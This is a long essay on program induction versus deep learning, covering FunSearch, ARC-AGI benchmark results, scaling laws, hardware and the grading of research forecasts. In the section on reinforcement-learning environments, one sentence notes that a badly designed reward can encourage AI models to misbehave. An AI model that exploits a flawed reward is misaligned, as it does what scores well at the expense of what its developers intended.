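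FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2023, turned this into a loop. One of its problems was to build as large a cap set as possible from the 6,561 (3⁸) lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set contains no three lists in line. Three lists are in line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different.

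The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the lists in order of priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a line. Only the function that assigns the priorities was left open. If it gives every list the same priority and the program goes through them in numerical order, the program keeps exactly the lists made of 0s and 1s. The score is then 2⁸, or 256. FunSearch tries to improve on such a starting point as follows:

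1. **Propose.** The language model receives two earlier priority functions, with the better one second, and writes a third.
2. **Run.** A computer runs the new function inside the fixed program, and discards it if it crashes or takes too long.
3. **Score.** The score is the size of the resulting cap set.
4. **Revise.** FunSearch stores the function with its score and uses high-scoring functions in later prompts. It keeps several separate populations, and from time to time replaces the worst of them with copies from the best, so that one early success doesn't take over.

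After about a million proposals, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Most proposals were useless, but this didn't do much harm because checking them took little compute and a wrong answer couldn't get a high score.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used stronger models and could edit whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

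FunSearch is much closer to evolution than to Bayesian concept learning, though both search for programs. It has no posterior, its preference for sensible programs comes from the language model's training, and it maximises a score instead of explaining examples. DreamCoder's line of research also turned to language models. In 2023 Gabriel Grand and colleagues built LILO, which kept the growing library but had a language model write many of the programs.

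### The ARC puzzles

ARC is a better test of program induction because each puzzle requires finding a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, who had predicted in 2017 that neural networks would merge with program-like modules, published ARC in 2019. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids that show a grid before and after a change, such as every shape falling to the bottom. The solver has to apply the same change to a new grid, either by writing and running a program or by producing the finished grid directly.

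The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, combined hand-written grid operations by brute force and solved about 20% of the puzzles. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt solved 50% of the public puzzles by having GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each one, keep those that reproduced the examples and repair near misses. But systems that gave answers directly, without writing programs, were improving just as quickly. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, the team MindsAI got the top score in the 2024 contest, 55.5%, with a network that adjusted its weights on each puzzle's examples and then gave the answer.

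In 2024 Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues, including Ellis, trained the same type of network on the same puzzles, once to write programs and once to answer directly. The network that wrote programs was better at exact calculation and at combining several ideas, while the one that answered directly was better at rules that depend on how shapes look. Together they solved more puzzles than either did alone.

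Chollet's ARC Prize foundation released a harder version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. ARC Prize reported that the winner that year, NVARC, scored only 24.0%. NVARC produced its answers directly instead of writing programs. First place in the 2025 paper prizes went to a paper on a tiny network that also produces grids directly, and second place went to one on a language model that evolves programs.

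Scores rose very quickly in 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original puzzles and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system whose agents write and test transformation programs in separate workspaces. It scored 87.22% in a contest, using an open model on four modest graphics cards without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had the top score in that contest, 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%.

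Case and Danger still tried program search without a neural network. Their system AlexNot, presented in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, evolves programs that compress the examples and returns several answers weighted by an approximate posterior. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. That score is far better than most people would have expected, but still far below those of the leading systems.

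| System | Date | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest's winner | 2020 | Searches combinations of hand-written operations | about 20% | |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method | 2024 | Writes programs | 50% (public puzzles) | |
| MindsAI | 2024 | Answers directly | 55.5% | |
| OpenAI's o3 | December 2024 | Reasons in text, then answers | 87.5% | |
| NVARC | 2025 | Answers directly | | 24.0% |
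| AlexNot | 2026 | Searches for programs without a neural network | | 13.3% (public puzzles) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Reasons in text, then answers | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| Frieder's agents | December 2026 | Write and test programs | | 87.2% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different computing budgets, so small differences mean little. By 2026 either method could score close to 90% with a strong language model, and no method scored anywhere near that without one.

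### Learning the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes games with no instructions or stated goal, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number people need when they first see the game. A score of 100% means the system completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best score at launch was about 0.5%.

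These games look ideal for program induction because a player can see what each action does, form a hypothesis about the rules, and test it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. A language model writes the rules of the game as a Python program, and a checker replays all earlier actions to see whether the program predicts what happened. The agent is repeatedly prompted to replace special cases with simpler general rules, an informal version of the Bayesian preference for short programs. It then plans inside its program and carries out the plan in the real game, stopping as soon as a prediction fails. With GPT-5.5, it scored 58.12% on the 25 public games and completed 15 of them.

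*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports even better results from a similar system called Schema. Schema reached 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games in the standard setup. On those figures alone, writing programs would seem to explain the whole improvement.

However, the standard setup also handicapped the model by discarding its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the company let it keep that reasoning and compress long histories, even though nothing required it to write the rules as a program.

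Rodionov (2026) ran the experiment needed to follow up on Schema's results. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* compared four versions of the agent. The first kept its theory of the game in ordinary text. The second had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify the program, and the fourth also had to check it against past observations. Each version played the 25 public games with two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

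| Model and effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Maintaining a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. Checking the program raised it in all four, but with the best model, the full program-based version scored only about two points higher than the text version and used more than three times as many price-weighted tokens. The average score roughly doubled from the weakest setting to the strongest. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level and scored 95.97%, slightly higher than Schema with the same model.

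Each version played each game only once, so differences of a few points could be luck. More importantly, the text version could still run Python at any time. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model gains little from being required to keep its theory as a program, not that code is useless.

Later models did well on games that weren't public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% in September 2026, when the model could keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It represented the games as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Faisal reported that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard comparison with 81.2%.

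Astra's shorthand is relevant to this debate because a neural network produced the kind of small, problem-specific symbolic language that DreamCoder was designed to learn.

### Language models that write probabilistic programs

The cognitive scientists behind the original programme also changed their approach. In the 2023 paper "From Word Models to World Models", Lio Wong, Gabriel Grand, Alexander Lew and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, used a language model to translate sentences about tabletop scenes into conditions on a program, then used ordinary Bayesian inference to reason from them. They still wrote much of each program describing the world themselves.

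In 2025 Wong, Tyler Brooke-Wilson, Katherine Collins and colleagues went further and had the language model write the whole program when it needed one. They called this a model synthesis architecture. One of their problems began with the result of a canoe race, "Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay", and a question about how strong Sam was. The language model first writes down in English what might matter, for instance that athletes differ in strength and don't always try equally hard. It then turns this into a program, which in simplified form might be:

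```
strength(person)     = pick at random, once for each person
effort(person, race) = pick at random, higher for stronger people
speed(team, race)    = sum of strength × effort over the team
condition: speed(Sam and Kay, race 1) > speed(Val and Gale, race 1)
query:     strength(Sam)
```

The inference engine then computes the answer. Inference is quick because the program contains only what is relevant to one question, whereas inference in more ambitious probabilistic programs had been slow. This approach also removes the need for a human expert to write the model.

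The researchers asked some participants to invent new facts, such as one athlete having slept badly, and asked others to judge the athletes given those facts. The system's answers were closer to people's than the answers the same language model gave alone, whether or not the model reasoned in text first. This is good evidence that the program helped that particular model, but weaker evidence about language models in general, because a stronger one might not need the program.

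In *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay in *Daedalus*, Tenenbaum (2026) builds on this work to argue more broadly that intelligence begins with the ability to model the world and choose actions, which mice and infants have without language. He thinks language then makes this ability far more flexible. He argues that the AI industry has this backwards because it treats language as the source of thought and everything else as a tool. He would start with probabilistic programs and use language models, possibly quite small ones, to build and connect them.

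His evidence against relying on language models is mostly that their abilities are uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on a difficult mathematics contest but couldn't play noughts and crosses. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on one for eight- to ten-year-olds. He also cites a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which models that accept images could name the colours of blocks in a tower but were poor at matching people's judgements of whether it would fall.

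Bayesian models do much better on the blocks. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum built one that reconstructs the tower from a picture and runs a rough physics simulation several times. It needs no training on towers, and the same simulation can predict whether more red or yellow blocks will fall if someone bumps the table. Cedegao Zhang, Wong, Grand and Tenenbaum later replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks". A language model translated the descriptions into simulation programs, which predicted people's answers almost as well as the picture version did.

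The case is stronger as psychology than as engineering. A model that reproduces people's judgements, including their mistakes, is evidence about how people think, but engineers usually want the right answer. The evidence about language models is also out of date. The blocks study tested models from 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, and newer models have learned the rules of unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. Language models' uneven abilities are a real problem, but the tasks they fail at keep changing, so an argument based on those failures needs constant updating.

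Tenenbaum's forecasts are more careful than those made a decade earlier. He expects that within two years, researchers will often take a day or less to program Bayesian models that used to take weeks, and will test them almost instantly. Coding agents make this quite likely. He also calls it "a reasonable bet" that combining Bayesian inference with language models trained on code can achieve a lot in both cognitive science and AI. He thinks his approach is well behind the industry's but closer to working than most people realise, and that larger experiments would cost only a tiny fraction of what the industry spends. He gives no date for an AI system that would compete with the leading models.

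He also acknowledges that the main gap is that cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code in every area where the Bayesian models predict people's reasoning well, and nobody does this for a child. The model synthesis architecture is meant to close that gap, but the prototype does so with a neural network trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it doesn't yet explain how a child would do it.

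### Vindicated or absorbed?

One reading is that program induction was the right approach and only lacked a good source of candidate programs. FunSearch found new mathematics by searching for programs. Frieder's agents learn each ARC-AGI-3 game fairly literally by writing programs. They test hypotheses and save the confirmed rules and useful scripts in files, without changing the model's weights. Lake and colleagues had hoped in 2016 that neural networks would speed up inference in structured models, and a language model that suggests programs does something similar.

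The other reading is that deep learning absorbed program induction. The hard part was knowing which programs to try, and networks learned this through gradient descent on human code. Hand-designed languages, constraint solvers and explicit priors have almost disappeared from the leading systems. A network can now write a program when one is useful, just as it can produce plain text or a direct answer.

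The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a program. After o3's result in 2024, Chollet suggested that the model was in effect searching for programs written in natural language. If any step-by-step reasoning counts, program induction has succeeded almost everywhere, but a claim that loose could not have been wrong. It is more useful to define a program strictly, as something a computer can run and check. By that definition the ARC results favour absorption, because systems that reason in text do about as well as systems that have to write programs, and the strength of the underlying network matters more than which of the two methods a system uses.

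Programs keep a clear advantage where a computer can check the result quickly, as with cap sets. The system can then succeed even if the network is wrong nearly all the time, and people can inspect and reuse the answer. Most of what people learn, such as how to hold a conversation or recognise a friend's face, has no such check.

The claim that machines would learn by writing programs was about half right. They do learn many new tasks that way, probably more each year. But they learned to program by predicting text, and no system that relied on program search alone came close to learning to do so.

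## Why the forecasts missed

Computing power is the most popular explanation for why neural networks pulled ahead of structured Bayesian models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He wrote that researchers treat the available computing power as fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge as almost the only way to improve a system. But computation soon becomes far cheaper, he argued, and search and learning can take advantage of this in a way that hand-written knowledge cannot.

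Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The speech example doesn't fit a simple reading of the essay. The winning approach in a DARPA-sponsored competition in the 1970s used hidden Markov models, a kind of generative model. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, add that Harpy, the system that beat DARPA's targets, also borrowed several ideas from its rival Hearsay. So in the 1970s a structured Bayesian model was the general, compute-intensive method, and it won. Decades later it lost to networks that assumed even less. Sutton's rule compares two methods with each other and doesn't specify how much structure is too much.

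The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that convolutional networks contain human knowledge too, because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued that built-in knowledge matters whenever data are scarce. A 2020 experiment by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google supports Welling's argument. They trained a transformer that had much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million photographs, and slightly better when trained on 300 million.

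### What a hundredfold increase in computation buys

Sutton gave no numbers, but a scaling law does. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to their loss L, the average error in predicting the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. No model can get below the first term, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so making both ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation.

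| Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the distance to the floor, though the exact figures are only illustrative because a 2024 re-analysis of the same experiments got different constants. Such an increase is expensive, but a laboratory can estimate the gain before paying for it. With rejection sampling, by contrast, a hundred times more computation lets a program match fewer than seven extra coin flips.

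Better sampling methods look more favourable. A hundredfold increase in independent samples cuts the sampling error tenfold, which is a faster rate than the scaling law's. But this only brings the answer closer to what the model implies. If someone put the wrong probabilities into the corner-kick program, more runs would only estimate the wrong answer more precisely. I think the most important difference between the approaches is that a network can use extra computation to learn from more data with more weights, which improves the model itself. Some Bayesian models can also grow with the data, but inference usually gets harder as they do.

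Computation and ideas are also hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the gains in training efficiency, extrapolated to 2025's computing budgets, to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. The other improvements tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. The two main changes help more as models get larger, so a researcher in 2015 with a small computing budget might have tried a transformer and seen little reason to switch.

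### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness the abilities of a predictor trained on a very large body of data. In November 2026 OpenAI released the average log loss of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on tokens from OpenAI's own code.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

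These figures are strong evidence against a stall but weaker evidence that computation explains the progress. If computation grows at a steady rate, the scaling law predicts that the loss falls more slowly each year, but here it fell faster. OpenAI plotted the losses only against time, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see them plotted against training computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used a small test set and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

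Anthropic replied with its own figures in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index:

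| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. GPT-4.5 very likely used more training computation than its successor, GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open models' capabilities at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as those of the best models overall.

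Computing power is probably the biggest reason that neural networks kept improving, partly because it helped researchers find better methods. 机器之心 reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the growth in capability, but he still calls computation perhaps the most important resource, because laboratories need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

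### Chips designed for video games

In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker of Google argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), Hinton and two colleagues showed in 1986 how backpropagation could train networks with several layers, but it took 26 years for computers to become powerful enough for the method to fulfill its promise. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games, greatly reduced the hardware needed. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in YouTube videos. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics processors.

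A graphics processor applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units suits such a chip well because it needs a million multiplications per example, and none of them depends on the result of another.

Probabilistic programs with branches run poorly on GPUs. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32. If half of a group takes one branch and half takes the other, the chip runs the two branches in turn, leaving half the threads idle each time. Ten coin flips that each lead to different code create 1,024 possible paths, so nearly every thread in a group takes a different one, and the chip does little more than a thirty-second of its potential work. MCMC is also hard to parallelize because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Running 1,000 chains side by side produces more samples, but every chain still has to search just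 as long for a good explanation.

Users can avoid some of this by writing models with a fixed shape, which helped Pyro. But Stanford's simple models are a clear counterexample to the hardware explanation. They ran on a graphics processor at a billion samples per second and still couldn't handle many detailed observations. Probability hardware also got some support. DARPA funded research on probabilistic analog computing, as Alspector and Dietterich mention, and Gamalon's founder had previously run a company that designed probability chips.

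Neural networks also had problems with hardware. Intel and Adaptive Solutions sold specialised chips for them around 1990, but ordinary processors improved so fast that the chips became pointless. Hinton's later capsules, which group units to help a network recognise objects from new angles, ran poorly on graphics processors, and Hooker cites them as an idea that hardware may have held back. Hardware probably explains much of the timing and size of deep learning's lead, but not why inference gets exponentially harder on some problems.

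### A new model for every subject

A team that builds models by hand has to design a new one for each subject. If it needs three months to write each model and make its inference work, covering 100 subjects takes 25 years. A team using a neural network can often keep the same training method and change only the data.

Rothschild traces this difference to the hypotheses that a Bayesian learner needs. In practice it needs a complete set of them, with a prior over the set, and cognitive scientists usually write the set by hand. A network needs no such list. It does need some way to score its guesses, but researchers found that ordinary data could often supply one. In text, for example, a network's guess at the next word can be scored against the word that actually follows, so nobody has to write questions for it. Rothschild argues that faster hardware and larger datasets would have helped little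 if researchers hadn't first recast language, image generation and games in this way.

This explanation fits the history of structured models closely. BPL never moved from handwriting to speech, and each of Picture's three programs needed its own inference settings. But deep learning now requires some of the same labour. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, according to 机器之心, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can encourage misbehaviour. Designing an environment is still usually easier than modelling a subject, because the designer only has to check whether an answer is good, not describe how the world produced the data.

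Language models can now write probabilistic programs on demand, so if the labour of writing them was the main obstacle, structured models should spread quickly over the next few years. They haven't so far, but the technique is very new. For now, labour is the best explanation of why successful demonstrations led to so few applications, although it can't explain why networks became so capable.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

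Explicit structure did not always lose. AlphaGo combined two networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, with a search through possible continuations, and this worked better than having a network pick moves from the board alone. The search relied on the exact rules of Go, which DeepMind had programmed in.

DeepMind measured the value of search with AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, the complete program had a rating of 5,185 and its network alone had 3,055. That gap corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1. Go has exact rules, so a computer can generate as many practice games as needed. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, and it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind had dropped human knowledge of how to play well but kept the explicit search.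 This is consistent with Sutton's view, which counts search as a general method, but it contradicts the view that a network alone is always enough.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, fits Sutton's argument less well. DeepMind built geometry into the network. The network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn, and rotating the whole protein doesn't affect the prediction. It also updates its estimates for pairs of amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between three points constrain each other. Scientists had determined only about 170,000 protein structures by experiment, and building in rotation meant the network didn't have to learn it from this small set. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won the field's main contest by a wide margin.

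Researchers later removed much of this geometry. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts atom positions with a diffusion model and learns about rotation from randomly rotated copies of its training examples, but it kept the groups of three. In 2025 researchers at Apple dropped those too in SimpleFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. However, earlier networks had predicted most of the roughly nine million structures SimpleFold trained on, so AlphaFold's built-in geometry had helped produce the data that made such geometry less necessary.

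Built-in structure can give a model an advantage when data are scarce, especially if the structure is general and works inside a network that learns by gradient descent. BPL's strokes helped it learn from scarce data, but they were neither general nor part of such a network.

### Current limits and permanent ones

Some forecasts missed because forecasters treated the current limits of neural networks as permanent. In September 2017, three months after Google researchers published the transformer, MIT Technology Review asked whether researchers had "wrung nearly all we can out of backprop" and suggested that progress might level off.

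Even experts in machine learning made this mistake. In summer 2020, Alspector and Dietterich wrote that attempts to learn extended conversation from examples had "largely failed", presumably because nobody had an effective way to represent what speakers believe about each other's beliefs. ChatGPT appeared two years later, although nobody had designed such a representation.

A well-known precedent dates from 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could compute only simple functions. The proof was correct, but it helped persuade most researchers to give up on all neural networks, including those with more layers, which nobody knew how to train at the time.

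Lake and colleagues were more careful. They hedged their conclusion and argued that the limits would last because gradient descent only adjusts weights within a fixed structure. That reason turned out to be wrong, but it was a substantive argument about how networks learn. Some of the limits have also lasted. Networks still need far more language than a child does, and small changes in wording can still cause them to make mistakes. This error therefore explains the confident claims of DARPA's directors and some journalists better than it explains the 2016 paper.

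People could make the same mistake about structured models today. In 2017, Tenenbaum told MIT Technology Review that he took inspiration from backpropagation, which had been "cool math" with few uses for decades. He said his own approach might need "another couple decades". By that timetable, it is too early to write off structured models.

### Forty million hot dogs

The same article compared a deep-learning system, which might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to recognise one, with a two-year-old called Susannah, who needs to see one hot dog. The comparison includes everything the network has ever seen but leaves out everything Susannah saw in her first two years.

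Critics often used figures that counted all of a network's training data to predict how many examples it would need to learn a new category. Suppose a network trains on 40 million pictures of all kinds and then learns 1,000 new categories from ten examples each. Counting only the new pictures gives ten per category, but dividing the original pictures among the new categories as well gives 40,010. The larger figure is useful for comparing all of the network's learning with a child's, while the smaller one measures how quickly the network can learn something new.

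Bayesians were well placed to notice this, because their own hierarchical models learned a prior from earlier tasks. There was also evidence from neural networks. In 2014 Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, used its internal features for other recognition tasks, and often beat systems designed for those tasks. Picture also relied on pretrained features.

But earlier training can't supply a prior where there is little data to train on. Alspector and Dietterich noted in 2020 that robots typically needed hundreds or thousands of trials to learn a new movement that a person could pick up from one demonstration. There was no collection of robot movements comparable to the text on the internet. Critics probably misjudged one-shot learning mainly because they counted data separately for each task. But a forecaster who avoided that mistake would still have had to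 guess that predicting text could prepare a network for so many tasks.

### Did deep learning win because it was funded?

The 2012 breakthrough in deep learning was not due to generous funding. Krizhevsky trained the ImageNet network in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. Neural network research had also gone through long periods with little funding, and most researchers had given up on it more than once.

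DARPA backed both approaches. Alspector and Dietterich report that it funded neural networks for eight years from 1988 and started a deep-learning program in 2009, four years before PPAML. Private investors also backed alternatives to deep learning. Vicarious raised about $250 million, although it spent part of that on industrial robots.

Companies' willingness to pay explains much of the growth in computation after 2012. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. The usual doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth must have come from buying more chips, choosing more suitable ones and running them for longer. The falling cost of computation that Sutton pointed to therefore explains only a small part of the increase.

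Researchers moved to where the funding was. In 2017, two founders of Toronto's Vector Institute surveyed local companies and found demand for ten times as many AI experts as Canada produced each year, according to MIT Technology Review. Some of the key people at DeepMind had been Tenenbaum's postdocs. If more researchers had stayed with probabilistic programming, they might have found much better inference methods. But with the existing methods, a bigger computing budget alone wouldn't have been enough. Funding mostly enlarged a lead that deep learning already had, and it continued because larger networks kept giving better results.

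### What forecasters could have known in 2015

Several of these explanations were available at the time. Builders of expert systems had learned in the 1980s how much work it takes to write down knowledge by hand for each subject. Chater had warned in 2010 about how much computation inference requires. Textbooks already described the mistake over Minsky and Papert's proof, graphics processors were already better suited to neural networks, and pretrained features already worked on new tasks. Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft had shown in 2001 that simple language-processing methods kept improving as their training text grew to a billion words. LeCun and colleagues combined much of this in their one-sentence forecast.

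Other relevant evidence appeared only after 2015. Researchers at Baidu published broad evidence that deep learning scales predictably in 2017, and OpenAI published scaling laws for language models in 2020. In 2015 the transformer didn't exist, and nobody had demonstrated in-context learning on the scale of GPT-3. It would also have taken unusual confidence to predict that companies would increase training computation by a factor of several hundred thousand in about six years.

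A well-informed forecaster in 2015 had good reasons to doubt that hand-built models would replace deep learning. But they could also reasonably have expected networks to stop improving at learning from few examples, because the best evidence against this didn't exist yet.

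## How to forecast which research approach will succeed

Most forecasts from 2010 to 2017 are impossible to grade. When Ghahramani wrote that probabilistic programming "could prove revolutionary", he might have meant a 10% chance or a 70% chance, and he set no date. A forecast needs a measurable outcome, a deadline and a probability before anyone can grade it.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade forecasts. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

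Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.64 if the event doesn't happen and 0.04 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 80% therefore averages 0.16 if eight come true, but 0.34 if only five do, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is q but announces p expects to score

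q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. A forecaster who believes 60% but says 80% to sound bold can expect to score 0.28 instead of 0.24.

Jianxiong Xiao's 2015 remark that Picture "aims to solve nearly all tasks in computer vision" could be rewritten like this:

> There is a 30% chance that at the end of 2020 a program written in a probabilistic programming language, using general-purpose inference, will have the best published result on ImageNet (recognition), MPII Human Pose (joint positions) or NYU Depth V2 (distances).

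No such program led on any of the three, so a forecaster who said 30% would have scored 0.09, and one who said 80% would have scored 0.64. Xiao can't be scored this way, because Xiao described an aim and gave no probability. The wording of the question also matters a lot. By 2023, the leading methods for reconstructing a scene from many photographs did render a guess and correct it, so the answer to a question about that would have been yes.

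Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, has bet on some of his forecasts, which makes them possible to score. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. The five include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Other people raised the stake to $500,000. Marcus loses if AI can do at least three of the five (The Next Web, 2022).

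The bet has a deadline and a threshold, but its coding task requires bug-free code, and almost no large program is free of bugs. The creator of a prediction market on that task, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, called the original wording "untestable" and softened it. A later bet, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), includes "Pulitzer-caliber" books and "Nobel-caliber" discoveries among its tasks, and fair-minded judges could disagree about both. On September 2, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero".

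*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a better format. In each of five areas, such as video and maths, it gives an easier task a probability of about 80% and a harder one about 20%. One of the easier tasks is to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. If the probabilities are right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be accomplished by the end of the year.

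### What a forecaster could have asked in 2015

Five questions would have helped a forecaster in 2015, and published papers already contained rough answers to most of them.

The most useful question is probably whether performance keeps rising with more computing power and data. To answer it, a forecaster needs results at several levels of both, not a single score. On Omniglot, for instance, a simple convolutional network improved far more than BPL when the training set grew from five alphabets to 30. BPL was still much more accurate, but it had little left to gain from more training drawings.

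A forecaster should also ask what it takes to extend each approach to a new domain. This was usually months of expert work for structured models and mostly new data for neural networks.

It is harder to judge whether a system can learn an ability it lacks or whether someone has to build it in. Language models learned from text how words connect to their meanings. The old view was that programmers would have to make these connections explicitly, as Robert Wright describes in a book extract published by Fortune (2026). Hinton said in 2018 that it "works much better" to start with no linguistic knowledge at all. To predict that an ability must be built in, a forecaster needs evidence that networks lack it today and a reason why more training couldn't supply it.

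Adoption by outsiders shows whether a method works without its inventors' help. Few people outside the groups that developed BPL and Picture used either one for their own problems.

The last question is whether the researchers chose their own demonstration. Lake and colleagues collected Omniglot themselves, and Kulkarni and colleagues picked photographs that suited Picture. ImageNet's organisers, by contrast, set the same test for every team.

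### Four other approaches

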